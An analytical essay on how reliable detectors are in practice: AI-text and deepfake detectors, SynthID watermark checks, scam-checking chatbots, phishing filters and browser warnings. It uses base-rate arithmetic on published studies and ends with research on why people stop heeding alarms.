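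A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of refined recent abstracts that it flagged fell only from 85% to 80%. A third label, such as Pangram's "AI-assisted", could help if it reliably separated light editing from full drafting, but it would still describe only the wording. A detector would be more likely to flag a student who dictates every argument to a chatbot and lets it write the sentences than one who copies a chatbot's argument in their own words.

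## How well deepfake detectors and watermark readers perform

A copied text keeps all its words, but a picture, video or voice recording changes whenever someone compresses it, crops it or records it off a screen. Detectors for these media therefore often have to classify files quite unlike those used to train and test them.

### Why laboratory results don't carry over

Compression discards fine detail, where artefact classifiers find most of their evidence. The human rights organisation WITNESS runs a service that passes suspicious media from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak describe one case, a suspected AI video of the president of the Philippines, in which the quality was so poor that detection tools were useless. Some of the experts turn down files of such low quality.

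Lost detail can also cause false alarms. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested image detectors in May 2026 and asked the vendors about their errors. ZeroGPT's chief executive replied that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can lead to flags on real images, and that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features. This is a vendor's explanation rather than a measurement. If he is right, the false positive rate (FPR) is higher on war photographs than on ordinary snapshots, and people have more reason to check war photographs.

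When Lin and colleagues compressed, blurred, rotated and recoloured the political images and videos in their benchmark, the AUROC of most detectors stayed within about 10% of its original value. They suggest that processing by social networks had already caused most of the degradation. They ran this check on research detectors and chatbots but not on commercial tools.

New generators are a bigger problem for detectors. Lin and colleagues tested three detectors from a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. One, designed for an older type of image generator, missed 99% of the fake images and all of the fake videos. Twelve academic detectors trained on a newer and more varied collection did better, but the best AUROC was only 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos.

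Partial edits are hard to detect for a different reason. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes photographs edited with a phone's own AI tools as the hardest kind of fake in its collection. Nearly all of each photograph is authentic, which pulls the score for the whole image towards "real". Recordings that mix real and cloned voices cause a similar problem, because the detector may give the whole recording a single label.

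Genuine files on social media also differ from those used in the laboratory. Lin and colleagues found clear differences between the patterns of coarse and fine detail in their real images and those in the real images of standard research collections, which consist largely of celebrity portraits, frontal faces and high-resolution photographs. A low false positive rate on those collections is therefore little evidence of how often a detector would wrongly flag a blurry screenshot of a rally.

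### Test sets with too many fakes

The choice of test data can make a detector look more useful than it is. *SoK*, a 2024 paper by Layton, Tucker and colleagues, found that fakes are the majority in most deepfake datasets, whereas attacks are usually a small minority in datasets for network intrusion detection, the problem Axelsson studied. In ASVspoof 2021, a leading test set for fake speech, about 97% of the recordings are fake.

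When a dataset has a high share of fakes, a larger share of a detector's flags are correct, but there are few real recordings on which to measure false alarms. Training on such data can also bias a detector toward labeling recordings as fake.

Layton and colleagues trained detectors on data with 90% fakes and ran them on nearly 150,000 real recordings. Every detector flagged more than half of them as fake. When they retrained one detector, RawNet2, with only 25% fakes, its false positive rate fell from 54% to 0.09%. That drop probably overstates the benefit, because the added real recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings that also supplied part of the test data. The detector may have learned to recognise the collection. The retrained detectors also got worse at catching fakes.

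Their other complaint is about the equal error rate, which most speech datasets use and about half use alone. It describes one threshold, which may not be the threshold in use. At the default threshold, three detectors performed like this on ASVspoof 2021:

| Detector | Equal error rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-wav2vec | 4.1% | 99.9% | 26.9% |
| LFCC-LCNN | 22.9% | 94.7% | 41.7% |
| LFCC-GMM | 25.5% | 44.2% | 8.8% |

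The last two have similar equal error rates, but one catches twice as many fakes and raises nearly five times as many false alarms.

Layton and colleagues then imagined a call centre that receives 4,400 calls a month. At a base rate of 1 in 1,074, taken from industry figures on call-centre fraud, about four of those calls would be deepfakes. SSL-wav2vec, the detector with the best equal error rate, would catch all four but also flag 1,182 genuine calls, so only about 1 flag in 300 would be correct. LFCC-GMM would catch two. The paper lists 38 false alarms for it, but a false positive rate of 8.8% implies about 387, which also fits the paper's estimate that 1 flag in 200 would be correct. LFCC-GMM would therefore miss half of the fraud, but its flags would be correct slightly more often than SSL-wav2vec's, despite its much worse equal error rate.

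A better threshold would help, but most flags would still be wrong. Even if the call centre could find the threshold where SSL-wav2vec's error rates are both 4.1%, it would get about 180 false alarms a month, and about 1 flag in 47 would be correct. When Layton and colleagues raised RawNet2's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, its FPR fell from 36% to 1%, but its TPR fell from 96% to 53%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that change would raise the share of correct flags from about 0.3% to 5%.

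The same detectors' flags are far more likely to be correct where fakes are common. If half of the recordings were fake, 79% of SSL-wav2vec's flags and 84% of LFCC-GMM's would be correct. Someone checking one very suspicious voicemail may be closer to that situation than to the call centre's.

### Voice recordings in the field

Those rates are for research models on prepared recordings, so they don't show how well a consumer app would work on a phone owner's real calls. The WITNESS cases give some idea of what goes wrong, but they are individual cases and yield no error rates. The experts were more confident about a clip that supposedly featured the president of Russia, because it had one speaker and no background noise. Loud music hid important traces in a recording attributed to the president of Georgia, and overlapping voices made it harder to analyze an alleged phone call between an Indian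 politician and an influencer. The detectors gave no conclusive result for a suspected walkie-talkie recording from the war in Sudan, because radio audio has different frequencies from the speech they were trained on.

Showing that a genuine recording is authentic can be just as hard. A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. The experts concluded that the video was authentic but struggled to give evidence for it. As anlen and Wojciak point out, it is harder to show that nobody manipulated a file than to find a manipulation. An expert can point to a seam or an impossible sound as evidence of manipulation, but a detector that finds nothing may have missed something.

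### Political images and videos from social media

Lin and colleagues at Purdue University collected 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media between 2018 and September 2025, mainly in the United States. They ran nine commercial tools on the images and three on the videos in September 2025.

The paper reports each tool's accuracy and its "false acceptance rate", or FAR. The FAR must be the share of fakes that a tool accepted as real, which is the false negative rate, because one AI model in the test labeled everything fake and had a FAR of 0%. The results are easy to misread because the paper in places treats a high FAR as a tendency to flag real material.

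That model's accuracy also reveals how many items were fake. It was right about 86.2% of the images and 81.5% of the videos, which means 200 fake images, 141 fake videos and 32 real items of each kind. (The paper's other counts, 18 real images and 27 real videos, don't fit these results.) With these totals, the number of real items that most of the tools flagged can be worked out from the published rates:

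| Tool | Fakes caught | Real items flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Images** | | | |
| Reality Defender | 188 of 199 | 4 of 32 | 93.5% |
| Is It AI | 176 of 200 | 0 of 31 | 89.6% |
| AI or Not | 176 of 200 | 1 of 32 | 89.2% |
| "Always fake" | 200 of 200 | 32 of 32 | 86.2% |
| Hive Moderation | 163 of 200 | 1 of 32 | 83.6% |
| Winston | 113 of 200 | 2 of 32 | 61.6% |
| Deepfake Detector | 83 of 200 | 0 of 32 | 49.6% |
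| **Videos** | | | |
| "Always fake" | 141 of 141 | 32 of 32 | 81.5% |
| AI or Not | 117 of 141 | 19 of 32 | 75.1% |
| Hive Moderation | 48 of 141 | 3 of 32 | 44.5% |

(The figures for Reality Defender and Is It AI fit only if one image is missing. The published rates don't pin down the counts for the remaining tools.)

Most errors on images were missed fakes. On videos, none of the three tools was more accurate than labeling every video fake. Hive Moderation had by far the lowest accuracy on videos, but it flagged only 3 of the 32 real videos as fake, while AI or Not flagged 19. These figures contradict the paper's claim that Hive tended to misclassify real videos as fake. A flag from Hive multiplied the odds that a video was fake by about 3.6, compared with 1.4 for AI or Not.

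Thirty-two real images are far too few to establish a false positive rate. The detector Is It AI flagged none of them, but its true rate could be as high as about 9%. Reality Defender flagged four, or 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 29%. Across that interval, if 1% of the images people checked were fake, between 3% and 21% of Reality Defender's flags would be correct. The difference between the two tools could easily be due to chance.

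The real items in the database are also unusual, because they are authentic images and videos that people had accused of being fake. They may look odd enough to fool a detector too. The political fakes include Photoshop edits, memes and cartoons. A tool that checks only for AI would correctly pass an ordinary Photoshop edit, but the benchmark counts that as a miss.

Lin and colleagues showed general-purpose chatbots ten still frames from each video, and the chatbots did surprisingly well. GPT-5 caught 89 of the 141 fakes and flagged 2 of the 32 real videos, a better combination than either commercial tool in the table achieved. Lin and colleagues think paid chatbots may benefit from searching the web. If so, some of this success could come from finding published fact-checks, which wouldn't exist for a new fake.

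### VendorBench-100

A newer test has an even smaller set of real images. In July 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues published results for 36 detectors: five commercial services, seven chatbots and 24 open-source models. They picked 100 images that they expected to be hard, of which 79 were fake and 21 real. The table shows the commercial services and two of the chatbots:

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real images flagged | Accuracy |
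|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 77 of 78 | 3 of 21 | 96% |
| Reality Defender | 66 of 79 | 2 of 21 | 85% |
| "Always fake" | 79 of 79 | 21 of 21 | 79% |
| GLM-5.2 (chatbot) | 71 of 79 | 21 of 21 | 71% |
| TruthScan | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (chatbot) | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 49% |
| Hive | 24 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 45% |
| Sightengine | 20 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 41% |

Calling every image fake would be 79% accurate, and only three of the 36 detectors did better. One of those three, an open-source model, flagged 19 of the 21 real images as fake. Because accuracy is misleading here, Deshmukh and colleagues rank the detectors by a correlation measure on which calling every image fake scores zero.

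They go too far, though, when they say that an organisation could plausibly trust Neural Defend and Reality Defender without human review. Neural Defend flagged 14% of the real images, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 36%. In the test, 96% of its flags were correct, largely because most of the images were fake. If only 1% of images were fake, about 6% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates. Some of the false alarms in the test may come from how the researchers scored its output. Neural Defend runs several checks on each image, and the researchers used the highest score, so one mistaken check was enough for a flag.

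The zero false positives at the bottom of the table are also weak evidence of a low FPR, because a tool that flags none of 21 real images could still have an FPR of up to 13%. TruthScan and Hive ranked the images well, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.90, but missed most fakes at the threshold used. A lower threshold would have caught more of them.

Hive caught 82% of the fake images in the Purdue benchmark but only 30% in VendorBench-100. The product may have changed between the tests, but the images were also very different. In VendorBench-100, 78 of the 100 images measured at most 256 pixels on their longer side. Pangram's image check would have rejected them because it requires at least 512 by 512 pixels. Rejecting images this small may be better, though it leaves the user without an answer.

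Deshmukh and colleagues call their collection a stress test and warn against treating its results as a measure of accuracy in everyday use. They ran each detector once and did not report error rates by type of fake.

### What a watermark can prove

A watermark reader avoids some of these problems because it looks for a signal that somebody added on purpose. A real photograph can easily have smooth skin or odd lighting, which a classifier may mistake for signs of AI, but the photograph is very unlikely to contain a long secret pattern by accident.

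Suppose a reader looks for a fixed pattern of 30 bits, and an unmarked photograph gives each bit at random. The chance that all 30 match is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. Compression may damage a few bits of a real mark, so the reader might accept any image in which at least 27 match. The chance of a false match is then

(1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060) / 2³⁰

which is about 1 in 240,000. The four numbers on top count the ways to have zero, one, two or three wrong bits. Tolerating more damage lets the reader recognise more altered images, but it also makes false matches more likely.

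This example is invented, and real watermarks differ in their details. But a watermark's developer can measure false matches on as many unmarked images as it likes, without guessing what future fakes will look like.

Now suppose that the generators using this watermark make 40% of all fakes, and that the mark survives in 90% of those images. The watermark reader then detects 36% of all fakes. If one image in 1,000 is fake, nearly 99% of the images it flags are fake, compared with 8% for a classifier that detects 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real images.

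A negative result is much weaker evidence. The watermark reader finds no mark in 64% of fakes and in nearly all real images, so a negative result multiplies the odds that an image is fake by 0.64. An image that had a 50% chance of being fake would still have a 39% chance.

Even a correct watermark match doesn't show whether AI made the whole picture or changed its meaning. The calculation also assumes that nobody forged the watermark and that the user receives the watermark reader's actual result. The second assumption was false more than once in 2026.

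### Contradictory answers from Gemini

In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary had posted a picture of the same scene that showed her looking composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes what happened when its reporters asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to check the White House picture for a SynthID watermark.

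Gemini's first response was that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in the picture and in a cropped copy, and The Intercept published a story saying so. When the reporters asked again, the response didn't mention SynthID and described the picture as an authentic photograph. The third response was that SynthID showed the picture was not made with Google's AI. Google said it couldn't reproduce the first result, and it never explained why the responses differed.

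The second answer was plainly wrong, since Levy Armstrong's lawyer said she had not cried and the White House didn't dispute that somebody had altered the picture. Nobody outside Google could tell whether the first answer was a false positive or the third was a miss. The reporters had no other way to read the watermark, and they hadn't kept the exact wording of their first question.

Schenk found a clearer fault in a later test, described in *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. He uploaded a real photograph and an AI image to the same Gemini chat and asked about each in turn. He tried both orders, then did the same with videos. In all four chats, Gemini gave the second file the same result as the first. It reported a real photograph uploaded after an AI image as marked, and an AI image uploaded after a real photograph as unmarked.

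The chatbot's answer about the second file in a chat therefore carried no information, however accurate the decoder was. Schenk suspected that the chatbot mixed up the results after calling the decoder, and he recommended starting a new chat for each file. On July 16, 2026, Google told him that it had fixed the problem worldwide, and his tests seemed to confirm it. It isn't known whether a related fault caused the contradictory answers in January.

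### Flags on apparently real photographs

In October, Google opened a public SynthID website where people can check a file without going through the chatbot. Two weeks later, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that the SynthID detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

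These could be false matches. It is also possible that someone retouched a photograph with an AI tool without the politician knowing, or that an editing app added the mark after a trivial change. In either of those cases, the flag would be technically correct but would still mislead most people about the photograph.

Five cases also can't show how often the detector is wrong. According to BriefTea's *Real or AI?*, Google says it receives a million verification requests a day. If most of those files were unmarked, a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce up to 100 false flags daily. An individual flag could then be very reliable even though journalists easily found mistakes. A low average error rate still does little to help a politician wrongly accused of posting a fake.

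### Fakes exposed by a watermark

In July 2026, a picture that supposedly showed Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely online. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). Сизов's *Система детектора дипфейків Google використана для розвінчання містифікації Макконнелла* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, noted that the mark had survived repeated screenshots. Screenshots can easily erase the faint traces that classifiers depend on, so this case illustrates what a watermark adds.

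The check worked because whoever made the picture had used a generator that adds the mark, as more generators now do. OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026, and by September Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) had used the mark to show that a supposed photograph of the British home secretary was generated with OpenAI's tools. But people who want to deceive can still choose a generator without a watermark, and those fakes won't appear in any list of watermark successes.

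A watermark sometimes isn't the best evidence that a caption is false. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* found a Google watermark in a picture that people had shared as a photograph of a march on May 16. The picture had been online since at least February, so it couldn't have shown the march whether or not AI had made it. Earlier publication would also have disproved the same caption on a real photograph of another crowd, which would have had no watermark.

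## Phishing filters and the warnings they show

A phishing email has to get past several checks before it does harm. The email provider filters it, the recipient decides whether to open the link, and the browser compares the address with a list of known phishing pages. Recipients can also report the message, which helps the provider find other copies. Each check removes some of the phishing, so the base rate is different at the next one.

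### One million emails

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 emails, of which 10,000 are phishing. The other assumptions are also invented:

- The filter catches 95% of the phishing and wrongly stops 0.1% of the genuine mail.
- People open links in 10% of the phishing emails they receive and in 5% of the genuine ones.
- The browser's list includes 60% of the phishing pages that people open and 1 in 100,000 of the genuine pages.
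- People report 10% of the phishing emails they receive and 1 in 5,000 of the genuine ones.

| Stage | Phishing | Genuine | Share that is phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Emails delivered | 500 | 989,010 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Links opened | 50 | 49,451 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Pages opened without a browser warning | 20 | 49,450 | about 1 in 2,500 |

About 91% of the filter's flags are correct, as are 98% of the browser's warnings. But people report 50 phishing emails and 198 genuine ones, so only 20% of their reports are correct. That share is low even though their false positive rate is a fifth of the filter's, because the filter has already removed most of the phishing. If they judged unfiltered mail the same way, 83% of their reports would be correct.

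The browser warns 30 people about a phishing page. If 18% of them continue anyway, about five reach the page, along with the 20 who got no warning. Most of the people who reach the page in this example were therefore never warned.

The phishing that gets through is also harder to recognise. Suppose 9,000 of the phishing emails are copies of known campaigns and 1,000 are new. If the filter catches 99% of the copies and 59% of the new ones, it misses 500 emails, 410 of them new. A second tool that catches 95% of copies and 50% of new emails would catch 90.5% of all the phishing emails, but only about 58% of those the filter missed.

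### What happens when people report

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) measured the reporting of suspicious emails at a company with more than 56,000 employees. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. About 21,000 people had a button for reporting suspicious emails.

The paper puts the accuracy of their reports at 68%, but that figure seems to include the simulated emails, which made up most of the reports. Of the 7,191 reports about other mail, 3,531 concerned harmless messages and 2,371 concerned spam or unwanted newsletters. The remaining 1,289, or 18%, concerned malicious mail.

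Reports can be useful even when most are wrong, if checking them takes little work. The company ran each reported email through a second automated tool, which it set to flag more readily than the main filter because false alarms mattered less at that stage. Its IT staff had to decide only 689 cases, about 1.5 a day, and overruled the tool in 50 of them.

One correct report can also protect many other people. In the last five months of the 15-month study, employees reported real phishing 918 times. The researchers searched for similar messages and found 252 large campaigns with 28,830 emails. Fast reports matter because campaigns are often short. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails came within five minutes of delivery. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the study.

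### Links that no list contains

A browser can warn only about pages on its list. Lu, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected 175,430 scam exchanges that people had posted on Reddit, mostly as screenshots of text messages and chats. They checked the 31,288 links in these exchanges against VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of more than 70 antivirus engines. Nobody had submitted 22,344 of the links for a scan, no engine had flagged another 5,729, and at least one engine had flagged the remaining 3,215, about 10% of the total.

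That probably understates how well link checks work. Software read the links from screenshots, so a link with one misread character would appear unscanned. Some links led to legitimate services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, which an antivirus engine shouldn't flag. People may also be more likely to post scams that their filters missed. Still, if the browser's list in the worked example contained only 10% of the phishing pages, 45 of the 50 people who opened one would get no warning.

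Half of the scams that Lu and colleagues collected were "reply-based", meaning that the scammers first try to start a conversation. They typically open with a message apparently sent to the wrong number, a job offer or a romantic approach. The messages often contain no link to check until much later, so a detector has to rely on their wording.

### Asking an app or a chatbot

WTOP's *Do artificial intelligence detection apps really work on scam messages?* (2026), an advice column, tells readers to skip scam-detector apps and ask a free chatbot instead. How well this works depends heavily on the model. Lu and colleagues gave four language models scam and harmless messages, with simple prompts like those an ordinary user might write. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. LLaMA 3.3, an older open model, did best overall, missing 6.9% and flagging only 0.5% of the harmless messages. Mistral Fraud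 flagged 60.2% of the harmless messages, so even if it caught every scam, a flag would less than double the odds that a message is a scam.

Other tests also found high false positive rates. In a preliminary experiment with artificial scam messages, *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4 flagged 17.2% of legitimate messages, but only 3.5% when it could consult labelled examples of scams. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), Gemini labelled 351 non-scam messages as scams, apparently out of 1,426 (about 25%).

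The same chatbot may also change its answer when given the same email again. In a study published by the security training organisation SANS, Bartell (2026) gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini identical suspicious emails six times. ChatGPT processed all of them but gave very inconsistent scores. Copilot processed fewer but was reliable on those, and Gemini's output was sometimes incomplete or malformed.

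#### Alerts during a conversation

Some phones now check for scams during calls and chats. Google's Scam Detection for Android does this on the phone itself, which protects privacy but makes it hard for outsiders to count its errors in real use. Research on similar systems shows that performance can vary widely.

*Beyond Detection* (2026) tested five language models as guards in 240 scam conversations and 60 legitimate ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never intervened in either kind, so its false positive rate of zero doesn't show that it could tell them apart. Llama 3.1 8B intervened in 24% of the scams and 32% of the legitimate conversations, so its alerts were slight evidence that a conversation was legitimate. Another model intervened in half of the scams and only one of the legitimate conversations.

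A research prototype described in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) did much better on recorded chats, missing 2 of 128 scams and flagging 4 of 150 harmless chats. All four false alarms were genuine wrong-number exchanges. The models tested by Lu and colleagues also missed wrong-number scams more often than any other kind. These scams are designed to begin like an honest mistake, so no detector can do well on the opening message alone.

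The next table shows what these error rates would mean for someone who checks only suspicious messages, half of them scams, and for a tool that scans every message in an inbox where 1 in 2,000 is a scam. The tests used different material, so the rows shouldn't be read as a ranking.

| Detector | Scams missed | Harmless items flagged | Correct flags if half are scams | Correct flags if 1 in 2,000 is a scam |
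|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 6.9% | 0.5% | 99% | 9% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 84% | 0.3% |
| ChatGPT-4 with labelled examples | 5.8% | 3.5% | 96% | 1.3% |
| Research prototype | 1.6% | 2.7% | 97% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, live | 75.8% | 31.7% | 43% | 0.04% |

Most of these detectors could help someone who is already suspicious. None of them is accurate enough to interrupt people about every message.

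#### Commercial scam checkers

There is less evidence about the apps people can buy. McAfee advertises a single accuracy figure for scam texts, more than 99%. Norton, Bitdefender and Trend Micro don't appear to publish any accuracy figure for their scam checkers. Norton's Genie, which has also been available inside ChatGPT since March, rates a message as safe, risky or likely a scam (Salivio, 2026, *Norton unveils Genie scam detection assistant in ChatGPT*). Without error rates, a user can't tell how much to trust a "safe" rating.

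Press tests are too small to fill the gap. KSL's *We tested 4 popular scam-detection apps. Here's what actually worked* reports that Norton Genie flagged a phishing message that the McAfee, Trend Micro and Bitdefender apps missed. In a Tom's Guide test, Bitdefender's detector caught all three scams the reviewer put together. A tool that catches three out of three could still miss up to 63% of similar scams, at the 95% confidence level.

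### Whether people heed warnings

Even a correct warning helps only if people notice and act on it. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) had 60 people in Pittsburgh buy cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own accounts. The researchers then sent them phishing emails about the orders and watched what happened when they followed the links.

| Warning | People | Gave information to a phishing page |
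|---|---|---|
| Firefox, blocking the page | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, blocking the page | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive pop-up | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The passive warning made no measurable difference. It could take five seconds to appear, and anyone already typing would dismiss it by accident. The blocking warnings worked much better. The paper reports that 79% of people heeded them, but its counts give 30 of 39, or 77%. Internet Explorer's blocking warning looked like the browser's common certificate warning, and several people who ignored it said they saw such warnings all the time. The two browsers' users may also have differed, because the study grouped people by the browser they already had.

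A warning can get people to leave a phishing page without convincing them that the email was fake. About a third of those who heeded a warning and left thought their orders would be cancelled, because they still believed the email was genuine.

#### Millions of browser warnings

People in a laboratory may feel safer than they would at home, or simply want to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, avoided this problem by counting what Firefox and Chrome users did when they saw 25,405,944 real warnings. The table shows the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the page:

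| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

A certificate error means that the browser couldn't verify a site's identity. An attack can cause this, but the usual cause is a badly configured site. Malware and phishing warnings come from Google's Safe Browsing list, and Akhawe and Felt say that nearly all of them are correct. Their study didn't measure this, and Felt worked for Google.

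Chrome's click-through rate for certificate errors may overstate how careless its users were. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times, clicking through any warning. That person would click through 90% of warnings in Chrome but only 50% in Firefox.

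Chrome users clicked through 82% of warnings about an unrecognised certificate issuer, the most common certificate error, but only 57% of warnings about an expired certificate. They also clicked through the issuer warnings faster, which fits the idea that frequent warnings get less attention.

Later evidence suggests that no single cause explains why people ignore warnings. *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users at the moment they saw a real warning. People gave varied reasons that depended on the situation, and habituation did not stand out as the main problem. However, the warnings had improved since the older studies, and people may not be able to report a habit they aren't aware of.

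#### Warnings on emails

The company that Lain and colleagues studied also tested warnings at the top of its simulated phishing emails. It randomly assigned employees to see no warning, a short one, or a detailed one that listed the suspicious features. Each group received about 39,300 emails.

| Warning | Clicks | Dangerous actions, such as entering a password |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 (10.1%) | 2,994 (7.6%) |
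| Short | 1,427 (3.6%) | 998 (2.5%) |
| Detailed | 1,289 (3.3%) | 893 (2.3%) |

Both warnings cut dangerous actions by about two thirds or more, and the small difference between them could be due to chance.

But the company put these warnings only on simulated phishing, so they were never false alarms. An ordinary email service shows them when its filter is unsure. Suppose it put a warning on 60% of the phishing delivered in the worked example and on 1% of the genuine mail. It would mark 300 phishing emails and about 9,890 genuine ones, so only about 3% of the warnings would be correct. The experiment can't show whether people would keep heeding warnings that are usually wrong.

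Training had the opposite of its intended effect. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for a simulated email, though they didn't have to read it. That group performed 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the group without training. In a later survey, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Employees who saw the page may have come to rely on the company's defences, but this explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey. The result doesn't rule out that compulsory training would help.

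### When ignoring security advice is rational

People who ignore warnings may have good reasons. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that security experts count the benefits of their advice but treat people's time as free. If advice lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, and an attack does harm H, following it is worthwhile only if

yearly cost of following the advice < Δp × H

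Suppose an attack hits 1% of people a year and each victim loses ten hours. Even advice that prevented every attack would save time overall only if following it took each person less than one second a day.

Herley estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 33 cents is worth about 2.7 minutes of work (the paper says 2.6). Checking the address of ten links a day, at one second each, would take about an hour a year. In the worked example, spending five extra seconds on every email would add up to nearly three hours for each phishing email received.

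Certificate warnings are Herley's most extreme case. He found no evidence that one had ever saved anybody from harm, and concluded that practically 100% were false positives. If so, someone who clicks through them loses nothing and saves time.

The field data partly support Herley. People ignored certificate warnings, which were mostly false, far more often than phishing and malware warnings, which were nearly always right. The accurate warnings also take little time to obey. Someone who sees ten a year and spends ten seconds on each uses less than two minutes, which is within Herley's limit.

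The share of false alarms doesn't fully explain whether people heed a warning. Firefox users obeyed two thirds of certificate warnings, while Chrome users obeyed fewer than a third. Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, which raised the share of people who heeded it from 37% to 62% without making the warnings more accurate.

Herley's use of average losses also obscures how much losses vary between victims. If 0.37% of people fall victim each year, as he estimates, $60 million in losses comes to about $90 per victim, and he notes that banks usually refund unauthorised transfers. But victims of romance scams often send the money themselves, and KSL's report includes a man who lost $500,000 to scammers. It can be sensible to spend more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of ruin.

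Certificate warnings may also deter attacks that then never show up in the statistics. Herley notes that phishers hardly ever used certificates that would trigger an error, because they didn't want to alert their victims. He also accepts that browsers can't do without certificates.

People can only guess how reliable a warning is. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, 2014) found that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had never visited, but responded less predictably when they knew the site. Past visits are evidence that a site is safe, but they mislead when a trusted site starts loading an infected advertisement. Chrome blocked the whole page in such cases, which Akhawe and Felt suspect is why users ignored its malware warnings more often in some weeks than in others.

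## Why people stop heeding alarms

Three employees might each fall for a phishing email for a different reason. The first sees a warning banner but ignores it because the last ten were wrong. The second has seen the same banner every day for a year and no longer notices it. The third sees no banner and doesn't recognise the email as phishing, because she hasn't come across any for months.

All three cases could be called "warning fatigue", but they have different causes. The first is the cry-wolf effect, the second is habituation, and the third is the low-prevalence effect, which can occur without any alarm. A remedy for one may therefore do nothing for the others.

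### The cry-wolf effect

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two ways of trusting an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions while it is silent. An employee complies with an email filter by deleting a message it flags, and relies on it by opening an unflagged message without checking it.

In theory, compliance should depend on the share of flags that are correct (the PPV), and reliance on the share of unflagged items that are harmless (the negative predictive value, or NPV). False alarms mainly lower the PPV, so they should weaken compliance, while misses lower the NPV and should weaken reliance.

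#### Probability matching

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms interrupted them. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

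Matching is a poor strategy if all the alarms look alike. When 75% of them are true, someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Under the cost rule for acting on a flag, people who can't tell true alarms from false ones should respond to all of them or to none, depending on the PPV and how bad each kind of mistake is.

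If people match, a detector's false alarms also reduce the share of real targets that anyone acts on, which becomes TPR × PPV. For the detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, that gives:

| Base rate | PPV | Share of targets flagged | Share of targets acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 90% | 7% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% | 43% |
| 10% | 91% | 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 99% | 90% | 89% |

A stricter threshold can then stop more attacks even though it detects fewer of them. Suppose it lowers the TPR to 70% and the FPR to 0.1%. At a base rate of 1%, the PPV rises to 88%, and people act on 61% of attacks instead of 43%. This calculation goes beyond what Bliss and colleagues tested, since their alarms were never less than 25% reliable. It also assumes that people can't check an alarm before responding.

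#### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

People who can check alarms may lose time to false ones. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steer a drifting target with a joystick while they watched a gauge for failures. The gauge was hard to read, and most of the students had a spoken alert that announced failures. Over 80 trials, 40 of which had a failure, one group's alert caught every failure but also raised 32 false alarms. Another group's alert raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The first alert's PPV therefore equalled the second's NPV, at 56%. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

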